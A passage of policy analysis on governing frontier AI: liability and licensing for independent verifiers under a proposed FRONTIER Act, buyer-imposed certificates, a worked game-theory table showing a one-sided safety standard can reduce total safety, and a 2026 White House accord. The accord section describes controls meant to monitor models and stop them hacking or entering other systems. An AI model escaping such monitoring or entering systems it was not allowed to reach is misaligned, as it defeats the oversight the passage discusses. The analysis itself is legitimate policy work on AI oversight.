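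The FRONTIER Act offers immunity to IVOs but not to developers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO that assessed the model only over a death or serious injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. They could not sue it over property damage. Without some protection, few organizations would risk assessing a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage, though similar protection did not make the credit rating agencies careful.

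The threat to an IVO's license remains. Commerce would have to revoke the license if models that the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This works much like the vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues studied, since an IVO could lose its license for problems it missed but not for those it reported. It also has the same weakness, because Commerce would first have to discover what the IVO had missed.

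### Conditions set by buyers

Buyers can require a certificate in their contracts without any new law, but they have to be large for this to improve containment. An operator that makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales would rather lose a customer that spends less than $100M a year than pay $20M for strong containment. Smaller buyers could reach $100M together by making the same demand. Governments are the most promising buyers because they have a reason to care about harm to outsiders, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set conditions on the AI they buy.

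A certificate that buyers demand will usually cover only what they use, as AIUC-1 does. If an operator keeps its most capable model for internal use, that model has no customers to demand a certificate.

Rules for buyers can even reduce safety. In 2025 Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari modeled a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. The companies share the revenue, and both can invest in safety. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the finished product less safe than having no standard.

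A simple version with invented numbers shows why. The developer moves first. The product's safety is the sum of the points each company contributes, and every point earns each company $1M. Contributing *x* points costs a company (*x*²/100) million dollars, so each additional point costs more than the last.

| Minimum standard | Developer's points | Second company's points | Total safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
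|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | $75M | $75M |
| 80 for the finished product only | 0 | 80 | 80 | $80M | $16M |
| 60 for the developer's model and 120 for the finished product | 60 | 60 | 120 | $84M | $84M |

Without a standard, if the developer contributed nothing, the product would score only 50 points, because the second company would not make up the difference. The developer would earn $50M instead of $75M, so it does its share. With a standard of 80 for the finished product, the second company has to make up the difference, so the developer can stop investing and earn $80M. Total safety then drops to the legal minimum. Any standard between 75 and 100 has this effect in the example.

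Laufer and colleagues also found in their theoretical model that standards for both the developer and the businesses that use its AI models can leave both sides better off, because each can count on the other to invest. The result supports placing duties on both.

The effect is most likely where one company's safeguards can replace another's. For example, a developer might monitor its agents less closely if the law required every business customer to monitor them. Customers cannot close an open connection in a developer's test environment, so rules for customers would not reduce that risk. The FRONTIER Act would preserve the states' power to regulate how businesses use AI. For developers too small for the federal audits, states could end up with rules for the businesses that use their AI but no state rules for how the developers handle catastrophic risk.

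### The White House accord

The White House has relied on a public pledge. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

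The accord calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

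The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the White House's account of what they agreed. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have set minimum internal standards and "will aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee.

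A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing with an auditor a month before the standards for its controls are due. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The announced terms also leave open who qualifies as independent, how much access an auditor gets, whether anyone outside the company will see the findings, and what happens after a bad report. An audit would satisfy the pledge whether the auditor spent three weeks with a few documents or six months inside the company.

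Signing is as easy for a weak operator as for a strong one, so, by Spence's reasoning, outsiders can't tell from a signature which kind a company is. The pledge could still have some effect, since the public can see whether each company names an auditor by the deadline, and any that doesn't will stand out. To make the audits useful to an insurer, the companies would have to publish what each audit covered and let insurers see the full report. The accord commits them to meet regularly to develop common standards, so they could agree on these terms without waiting for Congress, though a company that expected a bad report would have a strong reason to resist.
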